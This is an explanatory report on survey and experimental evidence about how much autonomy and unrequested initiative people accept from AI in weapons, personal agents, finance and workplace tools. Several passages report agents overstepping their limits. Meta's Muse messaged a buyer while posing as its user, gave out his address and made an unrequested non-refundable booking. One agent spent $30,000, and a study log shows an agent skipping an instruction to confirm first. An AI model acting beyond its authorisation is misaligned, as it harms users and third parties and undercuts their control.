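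Suppose an automatic gun guards a military base. It could shoot down a rocket that will land in ten seconds, or it could fire at a truck that has ignored a checkpoint and will reach the gate in two minutes. Both shots would defend the base, but the truck has a driver, who may be lost, and a soldier has time to look. Many people would probably let the gun deal with the rocket and want a soldier to decide about the truck. A survey about "defensive weapons" would mix the two cases. Urgency doesn't always persuade people to let an AI decide, either. They find AI decisions on nuclear launch almost completely unacceptable, although a president might have only minutes to decide.

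Putting a person in charge also does little good if that person has no time to check the machine's output. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, human crews were on duty at the American Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft. The batteries still misidentified a British jet and an American one as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

Automatic cyber defence can go wrong in a similar way. Blocking a suspicious connection has to happen quickly, and a technician can usually undo it. Striking back at the computer that launched the attack is seldom as urgent, and that computer may belong to a hospital whose network the attackers have taken over. *Adopting AI* described the software's actions to respondents only as "automated responses to cyber attacks", which covers both blocking and striking back.

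## Personal agents for travel, messages, money and emotional support

A personal agent is an AI program that does everyday tasks for one user, such as booking trips, answering messages or paying bills. It is meant to serve the person it affects most, unlike an autonomous weapon. People who already use AI would let an agent handle a fair amount of their travel planning and messaging, but would rely on one much less for emotional support. Most polls find that few people would let an agent spend their money without asking first.

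### Nine areas of life

The broadest comparison is *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey of 289 American adults that Sarah Wheeler and colleagues ran between April and July 2026. All respondents had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen scenario per area. Respondents said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The researchers scored the answers from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), with 2 meaning "a moderate amount".

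| Area | Two of the five tasks | Average automation wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels; making a packing list | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages; scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | Practising a language; making flashcards | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes; adjusting heating and lights | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Tracking a budget; cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
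| Work | Preparing expense claims; reviewing job applicants | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | Tracking medication; finding possible causes of symptoms | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories or articles; editing video | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

The gap of 0.89 between travel and emotional support is large, but a gap of about 0.1, like the one between finance and work, could easily be due to chance. The ranking also depends on which tasks the researchers picked. For example, a bad packing list does little harm, and a journal is an odd thing to delegate because people keep one to work through their own feelings.

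Medicine ranks above emotional support here, whereas people in the 35-country survey by Yankouskaya and colleagues were more willing to let AI act as a mental health adviser than as a doctor. The choice of tasks may also explain this difference, because the medical tasks here were mostly things patients do for themselves, such as tracking their medication.

Respondents also rated their trust from 1 to 5. Average trust was 3.02 for an AI agent, and about the same for a human worker (3.41) as for a human and an AI working together (3.43). Trust in the AI agent was highest for learning (3.33) and travel (3.32) and lowest for emotional support (2.49).

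People most wanted to automate travel tasks, but they offered a median one-off payment of $5 for one, the same as for emotional support and less than the $15 they offered for a work task. This may be because they are used to free travel websites.

The survey measured autonomy rather than initiative, because it defined an agent as a program that pursues "user-defined goals". The researchers also asked people who wanted at least a little automation how the AI should do the task, and the answers give some evidence on initiative. Of 2,156 usable answers, 13.4% requested monitoring, reminders or other continuing help. These people want an agent to alert them without being asked, but may not want it to act on the alert.

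In the same answers, 66.2% wanted help or suggestions, 48.0% wanted the AI to do the task itself, and 25.6% wanted both. For support in emotional distress, 91.9% wanted help or suggestions, and one person asked for "a sounding board". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person has the final say. The support for that conclusion is weak, because only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned approval, review or a veto. However, many people may have assumed they would have a veto.

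### Why privacy concern made no difference

The researchers used a regression to estimate how strongly each factor was linked to people's automation score, which measures how much automation they want, when the other factors stayed the same. Trust in the agent had the strongest link. Each extra point of trust went with 0.47 points more automation, so a person who trusts the agent "a lot" would want about 0.95 points more than an otherwise similar person who trusts it "a little". That difference is slightly larger than the gap between travel and emotional support.

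People who had used AI for the same task before scored 0.16 points higher. Scores were also 0.20 points higher for each extra point of wanting the AI to lead a human–AI team, and 0.07 higher for each point of expected savings. They were 0.08 points lower for each point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. The link with wanting the AI to lead is unsurprising, since the two questions are nearly the same.

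Concern about privacy averaged 3.32 out of 5 for both finance and emotional support, but only 2.34 for learning. Yet in the regression, its link with how much automation people wanted was practically zero, at 0.003 points. For two people who judge the same banking task, trust the agent equally and are otherwise alike, the regression predicts practically the same amount of automation, even if one worries far more about her data.

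Privacy may still matter. If fear of a data leak makes someone trust an agent less, the regression attributes the effect to trust, because it compares people whose trust is equal. A British survey suggests that privacy and trust are closely connected. The research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults with bank accounts in April 2026 for *AI Consumer Research*, a report by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Of these, 59% named distrust of what AI would do with their data as one of their three main barriers to using it for money matters.

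The links that Wheeler and colleagues found are all correlations, so trust may lead people to delegate, or people may come to trust AI because delegating has worked for them. About 62% of the sample had a positive view of AI and 54% used language models at least daily, so the averages are probably higher than they would be among the general public. Each scenario received fewer than 60 answers on average, which is too few to rank the individual tasks. Respondents were also imagining an agent rather than using one.

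### Money and misleading averages

Answers about personal finance were split. Complete automation received 17.0% of them, a share that only communication and travel exceeded, and no automation received 18.7%, a share that only emotional support exceeded. The average of 2.07 doesn't show this split, because a similar average could also result from everyone wanting a moderate amount of automation. A bank that half-automated every customer's budget would suit neither the people who want complete automation nor those who want none. Some of the split may come from the tasks themselves, since analysing a financial statement is quite different from cancelling a subscription.

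The FCA's survey asked about five services separately and varied how much the AI could do on its own. Each respondent saw one service in three successive versions. In the first, the AI only makes suggestions. In the second, it can act if the customer approves each action. In the third, it acts alone under rules the customer has set, which is a standing authorisation. The table shows the percentage of respondents who said they would definitely or probably use each version.

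| Service | AI suggests | AI acts with approval each time | AI acts alone under preset rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managing insurance | 46 | 39 | 24 |
| Switching financial products | 39 | 31 | 21 |
| Borrowing and credit | 35 | 31 | 21 |
| Saving and investing | 34 | 28 | 20 |
| Moving money between accounts | 24 | 21 | 16 |
| All five services | 36 | 30 | 20 |

For insurance and bank accounts, the AI watches for problems without being asked in all three versions, which differ in how far it intervenes. Willingness to use the insurance service falls by almost half from the first version to the last. Willingness to let AI handle transfers between accounts falls less, mainly because most people reject even an AI that only watches the account and makes suggestions.

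The type of service also matters less as the AI does more. The most and least popular services are 22 points apart when the AI only suggests, and 8 points apart when it acts alone. A survey that asked only about advice would therefore overstate how much more willing people are to let an agent handle their insurance than their bank account. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so some people may have rated the last one lower because the milder versions came first.

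### Whose interests an agent serves

A competent agent can still fail to serve its user's interests. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". It might steer people towards products that are more profitable for a company but suit them less. This would be hard to notice because each user gets different recommendations.

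Wheeler and colleagues asked directly about this kind of perceived purpose when they asked how far respondents thought the agent would favour its provider's business goals over their own needs. But they report no results for the question and leave it out of their regression. Some of the trust they measured may really be a belief about whom the agent serves.

In the FCA's survey, 63% of respondents were highly concerned that AI in financial services would recommend products or actions that benefit companies rather than them. But this was one of twelve possible dangers in the survey, and the average respondent was highly concerned about more than eight of them. Slightly more respondents, 68%, were highly concerned about misuse of personal data.

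Shoppers have similar doubts about advertising. In a poll for PayPal and the e-commerce company Commerce, 46% thought brands should not be able to pay for preferential treatment in AI shopping tools, and 55% wanted clear labels on sponsored content, according to FashionUnited's *More than half of consumers interested in using Agentic AI tools*.

Such doubts are reasonable, because the companies that offer agents also make money from what people buy and see. Infostart's *Ismét ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026) reports that Amazon has blocked Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, from buying on its site. Amazon cites privacy and security, and complains that Muse does not identify itself as a bot. But Amazon also earned more than $68 billion from advertising last year, and that income depends on people looking at its pages. Blocking Muse may protect both customers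 and Amazon's revenue, and customers can't easily tell which mattered more to the company.

### Polls on agents that buy

The share of people who would let an agent buy something without their approval is 6% in one American poll and 69% in another. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* reports the higher figure, from a survey of more than 2,000 consumers for the media agency Croud. *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*, an article from the payments-industry publisher PYMNTS, reports the lower one.

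Much of the difference is probably due to wording. Croud counted everyone who would let AI buy at least something without separate approval, and people were most comfortable with groceries and household essentials. Someone who would let an agent reorder washing powder but not book a holiday is counted in the 69%, but might well say no if asked in general about letting an agent buy on its own. Croud's announcement did not give detailed survey dates or a margin of error.

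People's behavior is closer to the lower figure. Infostart reports that in a survey by the National Retail Federation, the American retailers' association, 6% of people who use AI said they bought things with it, and 45% said nothing would persuade them to let it make purchases.

The fraud-prevention company SEON surveyed 2,026 American adults in October 2026, and 50% were uncomfortable with an AI agent using their card details to complete a purchase they had requested, The Paypers reports. Because the purchase was requested, the agent acting on its own initiative can't be the cause of their unease. SEON also found that 68% used an AI agent every week, but in February only 49% of adults told Pew that they used chatbots. Many of SEON's respondents were probably counting ordinary chatbots or voice assistants as agents.

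SEON also found that 65% of the 885 people who gave an opinion would hold the company behind an agent responsible if the agent made a fraudulent purchase. They make up about 28% of the whole sample.

People also hesitate to let an agent apply for credit, even when they would approve the application themselves. For *Giving AI Credit*, PYMNTS and the payments company Thredd surveyed 2,304 American consumers in late August and early September 2026. While 63% would let an agent compare credit offers, only 49% would let it submit an application, even with their final approval. An application is a commitment to a lender, so an error in it could matter more than an error in a comparison.

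A headline about a British poll makes resistance to AI agents look stronger than it is. TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* reports that 84% of 2,000 adults fear giving agents too much control. The 84% appears to combine the 34% who want agents to have no control, the 27% who want them to prepare things and wait for approval, and the 23% who would let them carry out routine tasks alone. If so, it includes half of all respondents who would accept an agent in some form. The research firm Censuswide ran the poll, but the article doesn't name the organisation that commissioned it.

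Few polls ask about AI that acts on its own initiative. PYMNTS's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* is an exception. It described an assistant that identifies needs before the consumer asks and then acts. Of 2,299 American adults surveyed in late 2025, 71% were at least somewhat interested in using it for health and wellness, 70% for travel planning, 66% for managing bills and 54% for school and parenting tasks. These figures include people who were only somewhat interested. Every scenario also involved a proactive assistant, so the poll can't show whether people would have preferred one that waited to be asked.

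By contrast, members of a public panel on legal services were deeply uncomfortable with tools that monitor information and act by themselves, even when the result was good for the user, according to the Legal Services Board's *LSB Public Panel AI Powered Legal Services* (2026). They were concerned about privacy and lack of control, which a more accurate tool would not fix. People may also be more protective of their legal affairs than of everyday tasks such as grocery shopping.

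### Messages in the user's name

In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's AI agent, sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address, and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived late at night, but Robb knew nothing about it. Meta says that Robb had authorised Muse to send messages for him and that it broke no privacy rules.

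Both accounts can be true. Robb had asked for a sale, which is a request for autonomy, and his permission was broad enough to cover messages he had not foreseen. The buyer had given no permission, and a false message led him to travel to a stranger's house. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents put communication almost level with travel, but the tasks they judged were drafting, translating, summarising, scheduling and dealing with customer service. Their answers are little evidence of how people would view an agent that bargains with strangers while posing as its user.

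An agent can spend too much when the user doesn't set a spending limit. A start-up founder told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*.

### A blocked payment and an unrequested purchase

A bank's fraud software might block a £900 payment to an unfamiliar account at two in the morning and text the customer. Another customer's personal agent might see a trip in her calendar and book a non-refundable flat for £900. In both cases the software acts without being asked, instead of making a suggestion. Infostart reports a case like the second, in which Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb for a Meta employee without permission.

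Most people would presumably mind an unrequested booking more than a bank's fraud block. Fraud detection is already a familiar part of banking, but there seems to be no poll on whether customers accept blocks they didn't request, so the comparison has to be based on how the two cases differ.

One difference is that a mistake by the agent does more harm. If the bank blocks five such payments and only one is fraudulent, four customers each spend five minutes confirming a genuine payment, and the fifth avoids losing £900. If the agent makes five bookings and gets four right, roughly the success rate of the best AI models in shopping tests by the card company Visa, four customers each save half an hour, and the fifth loses £900. The bank's software can therefore be worth having even if most of the payments it blocks are genuine, but an agent probably needs to be right more than four times out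 of five.

The bank's purpose is also easier to see. Fraud can cost both the bank and the customer money, so both usually want to stop it. The customer with the new booking may suspect that it was made to earn a commission.

A block can still do real harm, such as by holding up a deposit on the day it is due or leaving a traveller abroad without a working card. Some automatic purchases are easy to undo. Amazon's shopping assistant will buy an item when its price falls to a level the customer has set, then allow 24 hours to cancel. The customer has already chosen the product and the price, so the agent has little left to get wrong. Downes explains in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, written for the consumer group Which?, that British payment rules largely prevent fully autonomous buying for now because they require "active consent" at the point of sale.

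The two cases also differ in who pays for a mistake. American rules let cardholders dispute unauthorised charges, but banks warn that a customer who authorised an agent may have to pay if it misunderstood her, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares authorising an agent to lending someone your card, because the bank treats whatever they buy as a purchase you allowed. American Express has promised to cover eligible customers for errors by certain agents. With that cover, a customer would lose mostly time over a wrong booking, much as with a wrongly blocked payment.

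## Unrequested help at work

An unrequested slide deck does less damage than an unrequested flat booking, because the recipient can delete the deck. People may still resent it, since it can imply that they can't do their job. Researchers have tested initiative most directly in office and software work, by keeping the task the same and varying whether the worker asked for help.

### Two experiments with a client presentation

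*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two vignette experiments with full-time US workers recruited online. Participants imagined being on a consulting team and preparing a presentation for a client.

In the first experiment, 761 people read about help from either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, who wrote on Microsoft Teams. Some read that they had asked for help and the helper had agreed. Others read that a message had popped up while they were working: "Hey, let me help you with this." The helper then told them to upload the data and promised some ideas for the next meeting.

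The second experiment, with 571 people, compared two levels of intervention by an invented PowerPoint add-on called PPointAI. In one version, the add-on offered to help and waited for the user to accept. In the other, it said it had taken the liberty of helping and attached a draft presentation based on the user's data. A third group read that they had asked for help themselves.

Harari and Amir measured self-threat by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with five statements. One was that the helper made them question their competence, and another was that using its ideas would probably lower their status. Participants also rated how willing they were to accept the help (1 to 7), how likely they were to use the technology again (out of 100) and how much they expected the help to improve their performance (1 to 7). The table shows the averages.

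| Version | Self-threat | Willingness to accept | Future use | Expected benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| Taylor, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 | 80.5 | 5.79 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 | 66.1 | 5.31 |
| Taylor, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 | 72.5 | 5.44 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 | 57.2 | 5.08 |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| PPointAI, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 | 58.7 | 5.52 |
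| PPointAI offers and waits | 2.93 | 4.88 | 51.5 | 5.27 |
| PPointAI delivers a draft | 2.84 | 5.08 | 55.6 | 5.38 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help in both experiments. In the first, self-threat averaged 2.76 after unrequested help and 2.10 after requested help, but these figures combine ChatGPT and Taylor. For ChatGPT alone, the averages were 2.70 and 2.37. That difference is half as large as the combined one and equals about a quarter of a standard deviation.

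A score of 4 is neutral on these scales. Participants welcomed AI help less when they hadn't asked for it, but in every version the average participant denied feeling threatened and was willing to accept the help.

Harari and Amir argue that people are less willing to accept unrequested help because of self-threat. In their first experiment, unrequested help raised self-threat by 0.66 points, and each extra point of self-threat went with 0.42 points less willingness to accept help. Self-threat would therefore explain a fall in willingness of about 0.28 points (0.66 × 0.42), but the actual fall was about 0.65 points. So even on their account, self-threat explains less than half of the reluctance, and the rest must come from something else, such as the interruption or a loss of control.

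The true share could be even smaller. The researchers randomly assigned the type of help but not the feeling of threat, so someone who already disliked ChatGPT might both agree with the negative statements and refuse its help. A stronger test would be to reassure half the participants about their own abilities first, then check whether they minded unrequested help less than the others did.

Harari and Amir acknowledge that the versions differed in other ways besides initiative. Someone who asks for help has already decided that they need it, but someone who gets a pop-up may not need any. Users who get a pop-up from ChatGPT could also wonder how ChatGPT had access to their work.

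### A colleague who volunteers

People found unrequested help from Taylor about as threatening as unrequested help from ChatGPT (2.83 against 2.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance), so the threat doesn't seem to come from the helper being a machine. About 9% of people in the ChatGPT groups later named Taylor as the helper, which may have made the comparison slightly less reliable.

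Offering help without being asked raised self-threat by a full point for Taylor but only a third of a point for ChatGPT, because people already found ChatGPT more threatening than Taylor when they had asked for the help. Harari and Amir suggest that asking a colleague for a favour feels normal because one can return it later, and that this doesn't apply to an AI. They didn't measure whether participants thought about returning favours, so this is a guess. People may also feel that asking ChatGPT to do part of their job means admitting that it could do the job.

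Participants were more willing to accept unrequested help from Taylor, a colleague (5.46), than from ChatGPT (4.91). They found the two about equally threatening, so self-threat can't explain the preference. They were as willing to accept help Taylor had volunteered as help they had requested from ChatGPT. Some of this preference may come from doubts about the quality of ChatGPT's work, since participants also expected less benefit from its help.

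### Does it help to ask first?

Software designers often add a confirmation step to make unprompted suggestions less intrusive. In the second experiment, this step did not measurably reduce self-threat, which averaged 2.93 when PPointAI offered help and waited, and 2.84 when it delivered a draft without asking.

Asking first may still have some effect. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that it could have reduced self-threat by up to about 0.2 points or raised it by nearly 0.4. But unrequested help was about 0.4 points more threatening than requested help whether or not the AI asked first, so asking probably doesn't remove most of the added threat. If the offer implies that the user is struggling, following it with "Would you like me to proceed?" doesn't change that.

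The polite version also left people with more to do, because they still had to upload their data, while the other version gave them a draft. The draft was harmless, since a user who didn't like it could ignore it. That wouldn't be true if PPointAI had emailed it to the client, so we can infer little from the result about whether an agent should ask before it spends money or contacts somebody. Self-threat is also only one reason to want a say. A person who feels no more insulted by a finished draft than by an offer may still object that the software used her data without permission.

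### Competence and identity

Three studies by overlapping groups of researchers in Germany support the idea of self-threat and suggest when it is strongest. *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier and colleagues, 2024) used a vignette about a programmer coding a new feature with access to an AI agent called CoCreator. Unrequested help reduced people's competence-based self-esteem (how capable they felt) more than requested help did, which made them less satisfied with the system.

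Accounts of this study differ on when people minded the help most. A summary of Diebel and colleagues' work on the website of Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, describes a stronger effect among users who knew more about AI. Harari and Amir describe a stronger effect when the AI itself was more knowledgeable. If the first account is right, teaching employees about AI could make them resent its unrequested help more.

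In an experiment with 199 software developers, Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023) found that unprompted help from an AI increased self-threat only if the AI was more competent than the developer (*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*). Harari and Amir cite similar research on human helpers, which found that unrequested help is especially threatening when it comes from someone of higher status.

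If this holds outside the experiment, better AI could make unrequested help both more useful and less welcome. Developers may get used to it, just as few accountants can feel diminished by a spreadsheet that adds faster than they do. But that comparison is limited, because adding was never the part of the job accountants were proudest of.

Initiative seems to bother people most in the part of the job they identify with. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) reports a vignette experiment with 135 people in which unrequested help increased self-threat more when the task mattered to a person's identity. A keen programmer would presumably mind an AI rewriting her code unasked more than she would mind it filling in her expense claim. Harari and Amir chose a client presentation because other people would see and judge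 it, so their results probably overstate the threat in routine work that nobody sees, and may understate it in highly skilled tasks such as programming.

The three German studies share authors and much of their theory, so they are not fully independent. Harari and Amir are a separate team and found the same basic effect with larger samples, so their experiments are a more valuable check.

### An agent that ignores an instruction

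Whether an agent asked before acting mattered a great deal in the user study by Oh and colleagues. The 30 participants, students and professionals familiar with AI agents, read logs of an agent's behaviour over a week. In one log, the user is taking a language class and tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On the second day the agent asks, and the user agrees. On the fourth day it finds a free slot, adds a session and a reminder without asking, and tells the user afterwards. The session covers the right material and doesn't clash with anything.

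Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had been doing what its user wanted did more or less than that. It rose by only 1.27 points when the agent went back to doing what the user wanted. In logs where one such mismatch came between two correct actions, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the agent's last action as highly appropriate.

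The 1.86-point fall is an average over all mismatches, including cases where the agent did too little. One participant stopped trusting an agent that kept asking for approval after its user had told it not to. But going too far seems to be the worse mistake. In 68% of comparisons where the user had demanded approval, participants chose an agent that asked but left out some details over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had told the agent to go ahead, participants chose incomplete work over a needless question in only 15% of comparisons.

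These results may be compatible with Harari and Amir's finding that asking first made no clear difference, because nobody had told PPointAI to ask. Oh and colleagues' participants seem to have judged the agent on whether it followed its instructions, regardless of their own preferences. When two agents did equally good work, participants preferred the one that respected the user's wishes in 86% of cases when they shared those wishes and 91% when they didn't. The studies also measured different things. An agent that disobeys can lose someone's trust without making them doubt their own competence.

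Timing also affected whether participants would accept help. They would accept correct help that competed with their current work in only 27% of cases, but help prepared overnight in 98%, even if it needed correcting the next morning. The scenarios made this choice rather easy. In one, immediate help left too little of the user's AI allowance to finish a job application due that evening.

In a fairer comparison, there was no conflict over deadlines or resources, and the user needed only ten minutes to review the work. Participants still preferred overnight help in 64% of cases. Some reluctance to accept unrequested help therefore probably comes from not wanting to lose concentration. One participant who chose immediate help wanted to be there to correct the agent if it went in the wrong direction.

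### Help from smart glasses

The most favourable evidence comes from a system for everyday life rather than the office. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built for smart glasses that uses video, sound, movement and location to work out when its wearer might need something. It might show the next train as the wearer approaches a station, or compare online prices while she looks at a product.

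Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of their daily lives in five cities and later rated the help that ProAgent and some rival systems generated from the recordings. Of the volunteers, 85% were positive about the experience and willing to use ProAgent in daily life, and 75% found its help useful. When rating intrusiveness, 75% did not find the help intrusive and 25% were neutral.

These are high ratings for an assistant that acts unasked, but Yang and colleagues had participants judge its help from recordings of situations they had already been through, so a badly timed message could not disrupt what they were doing. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 24, and most had never used a proactive assistant. No version of ProAgent waited for a request, so the study can't show that people preferred an assistant that takes initiative to one they have to ask.

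Still, the participants' comments help explain when people welcome initiative. They preferred concrete information, such as an arrival time, to a message asking whether they needed help, which many saw as a pointless interruption. This fits the finding that PPointAI's polite offer brought no benefit. An arrival time is also easy to ignore and implies no judgement of how well the traveller does her job.

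Some people liked price comparisons for expensive products but not for cheap everyday goods, while others thought they felt like advertising. The second group was reacting to what they thought the comparisons were for, which more accurate prices would not change.

### Where developers draw the line

Studies of workers' preferences cover far more tasks than these experiments, but they measure autonomy rather than initiative. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked software developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models sorted the free-text answers into five levels of autonomy using fixed rules, and two researchers who checked a sample largely agreed with the sorting.

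At the lowest level, AI has no part in the task. At the second, it makes suggestions. At the third, it produces the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it. At the fourth, it decides and acts unless the developer stops it, and at the fifth, it acts with little or no human involvement. The 448 developers gave 1,535 usable answers about particular tasks. In 74% of these answers, the developer wanted to keep at least the right to approve the AI's work. Developers accepted the fourth level in 10% of answers and the fifth in 16%.

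The limits varied with the kind of work. The last column of the table shows the odds of accepting more autonomy for each kind of work, relative to development.

| Kind of work | Examples | Typical highest level accepted | Odds compared with development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality and risk | Testing, code review, security | AI produces, developer approves | 1.67 |
| Development | Coding, fixing bugs | AI produces, developer approves | 1 |
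| Infrastructure and operations | Deployment, monitoring | AI produces, developer approves | 0.79 (may be chance) |
| Design and planning | System design, project management | AI suggests | 0.42 |
| Learning, communication and mentoring | Documentation, onboarding | AI suggests | 0.33 |

Developers gave AI the most freedom in checking work, where a further check does little harm and may catch a mistake. Several wanted it to find bugs or security problems early, which suggests they would welcome some initiative there. They gave it the least freedom in work with other people, and one called mentoring "a human thing that shouldn't be handed off to technology". Documentation was an exception within this kind of work, as developers were often happy to let AI write it for their approval.

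Developers who identified more strongly with a task accepted less AI autonomy in it, which fits the experiments on identity. The link was weak and mainly concerned who makes the decisions. A one standard deviation increase in identification was associated with 22% lower odds of letting AI decide without approval, but had no clear link with letting AI produce work for the developer to check.

Responsibility matters as well as pride. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all, with 18% lower odds for each standard deviation increase in accountability. One pointed out that approving code "puts my name on it". A developer may want to write the code herself simply because she will have to answer for it if it fails. Developers facing heavy demands had 20% higher odds of letting AI decide. They may hand over work they would rather have kept,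 so delegation is not always a sign of trust.

The kind of work, the developers' feelings about it, and their experience and attitudes together explained only about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy they accepted. Adding each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised this to 49%, so a company that set one level for all its programmers would probably annoy many of them.

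Choudhuri and colleagues invited 8,000 developers, of whom 1,193 responded, and excluded 412 people whose written answers had too little content. Developers with strong opinions are probably overrepresented as a result. Microsoft also sells AI coding tools and encourages its staff to use them, so developers elsewhere may want tighter limits.

In a broader study, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 American workers about tasks from their own jobs, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The results were similarly mixed. Workers were positive about automating 46% of the tasks, often because it would free time for more valuable work. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI.

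The two studies don't show whether workers want AI to start tasks by itself. For example, an agent that watches the code every night and leaves a list of suspected faults for the morning starts work without being asked, but on the developers' five-level scale it only makes suggestions.

### Imagined help and help in use

Participants in the vignette experiments reacted to a single imaginary encounter, but at work the same software may interrupt a worker thirty times a day. Her sense of threat could fade as she learns that it interrupts everyone, or grow if she suspects that her employer is counting how often she accepts its help. Harari and Amir measured intentions rather than use, and they note that their results can't establish whether self-threat reduces adoption.

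People also can't always predict what they will find acceptable. ProAgent's participants marked the moments in their recordings when they would want help. Some of the system's apparent false alarms were offers of help at other moments that participants might accept once they saw them, such as a reminder to get up after sitting for a long time. A survey that asked them in advance would have counted such a reminder as unwanted.

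Evidence from real workplaces is older and mixed. Harari and Amir cite a 2016 field study of a workplace assistant, which found that the assistant's unprompted help risked interrupting people and that they often didn't use it. Microsoft had learned something similar from Clippy, the animated paperclip in Office 97 that offered help when someone seemed to be writing a letter. So many users disliked Clippy that Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001.

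Programmers have been more tolerant of GitHub Copilot, which displays suggested code in grey while they type. In 2023 Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, and colleagues reported that nearly a million users had accepted about 30% of its suggestions on average. Most suggestions were therefore unwanted, but programmers can reject one by continuing to type. They have also usually installed Copilot or agreed to use it, so it has their standing permission to suggest code. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the rejected suggestions annoyed them, and it leaves out people who turned suggestions off.

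An experiment with working software can compare assistants that take initiative with ones that don't, which usage figures can't. Valerie Chen and colleagues (2025) gave programmers coding assistants that either only answered questions or also made suggestions unasked. Programmers got more done with the assistants that made suggestions, so any threat they felt did not outweigh the practical benefit. They were noticeably less keen on a version that made suggestions more often.

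## Why acceptance differs between fields

People seem to accept or reject a use of AI mainly because of what they think it will do, and to whom, rather than because they like or dislike machines in general. Researchers have proposed other explanations, such as how objective a task is and how much experience people have with AI. Very few of their studies examine whether the AI acted without being asked.

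### Objective and subjective tasks

People trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. They call a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. In one experiment, they ran Facebook ads offering dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human's ad and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%.

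Clicks are real choices rather than survey answers, but they don't commit anyone to anything. Facebook's software also helps decide who sees each ad, so the four audiences may have differed.

Dating and finance differ in many ways besides objectivity, so a better test keeps the task the same and changes only its description. Castelo and colleagues tested how much people would rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Some participants read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. The average reliance score was 0.41 with the numerical description and 0.22 with the emotional one. Among people who had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, the gap almost disappeared (0.40 against 0.36). People therefore seem to consider whether the algorithm has the abilities the task needs.

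Describing dating differently can also make people more interested in an algorithm's advice about it. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes another pair of Facebook ads, both for an algorithm's dating advice. More people clicked on the ad that said studies had shown that using measurable data is the best way to choose a partner. But this ad also claimed that the method works, so people may have clicked for that reason rather than because they saw dating as more objective.

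Objectivity could explain both ends of Pew's ranking, where weather forecasting came near the top and matchmaking near the bottom. It explains attitudes to driving poorly, because most American drivers are afraid to ride in a self-driving car (Self-driving cars and automatic braking), even though crashes are as easy to count as rainy days. Castelo and colleagues also found that people rely less on algorithms when the stakes are higher, which explains driving better. Mathematics is objective and its stakes are usually low, so both findings suggest that people would accept AI there.

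### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) popularized the term "algorithm aversion". An earlier review of 136 studies had found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average, yet people often chose the human. In their experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative.

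Participants in this work became averse to the algorithm after they had seen it fail. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that participants in the control groups chose the algorithm more often than a human's forecast. Other researchers have nevertheless often cited the work as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

Logg and colleagues found the opposite of aversion in their experiments. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw another estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and could then revise their guess. Some read that the estimate came from other people, and some that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when it was attributed to the algorithm, but only 30% when it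 was attributed to people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would end up at 152 with the algorithm's advice and at 149 with the human advice.

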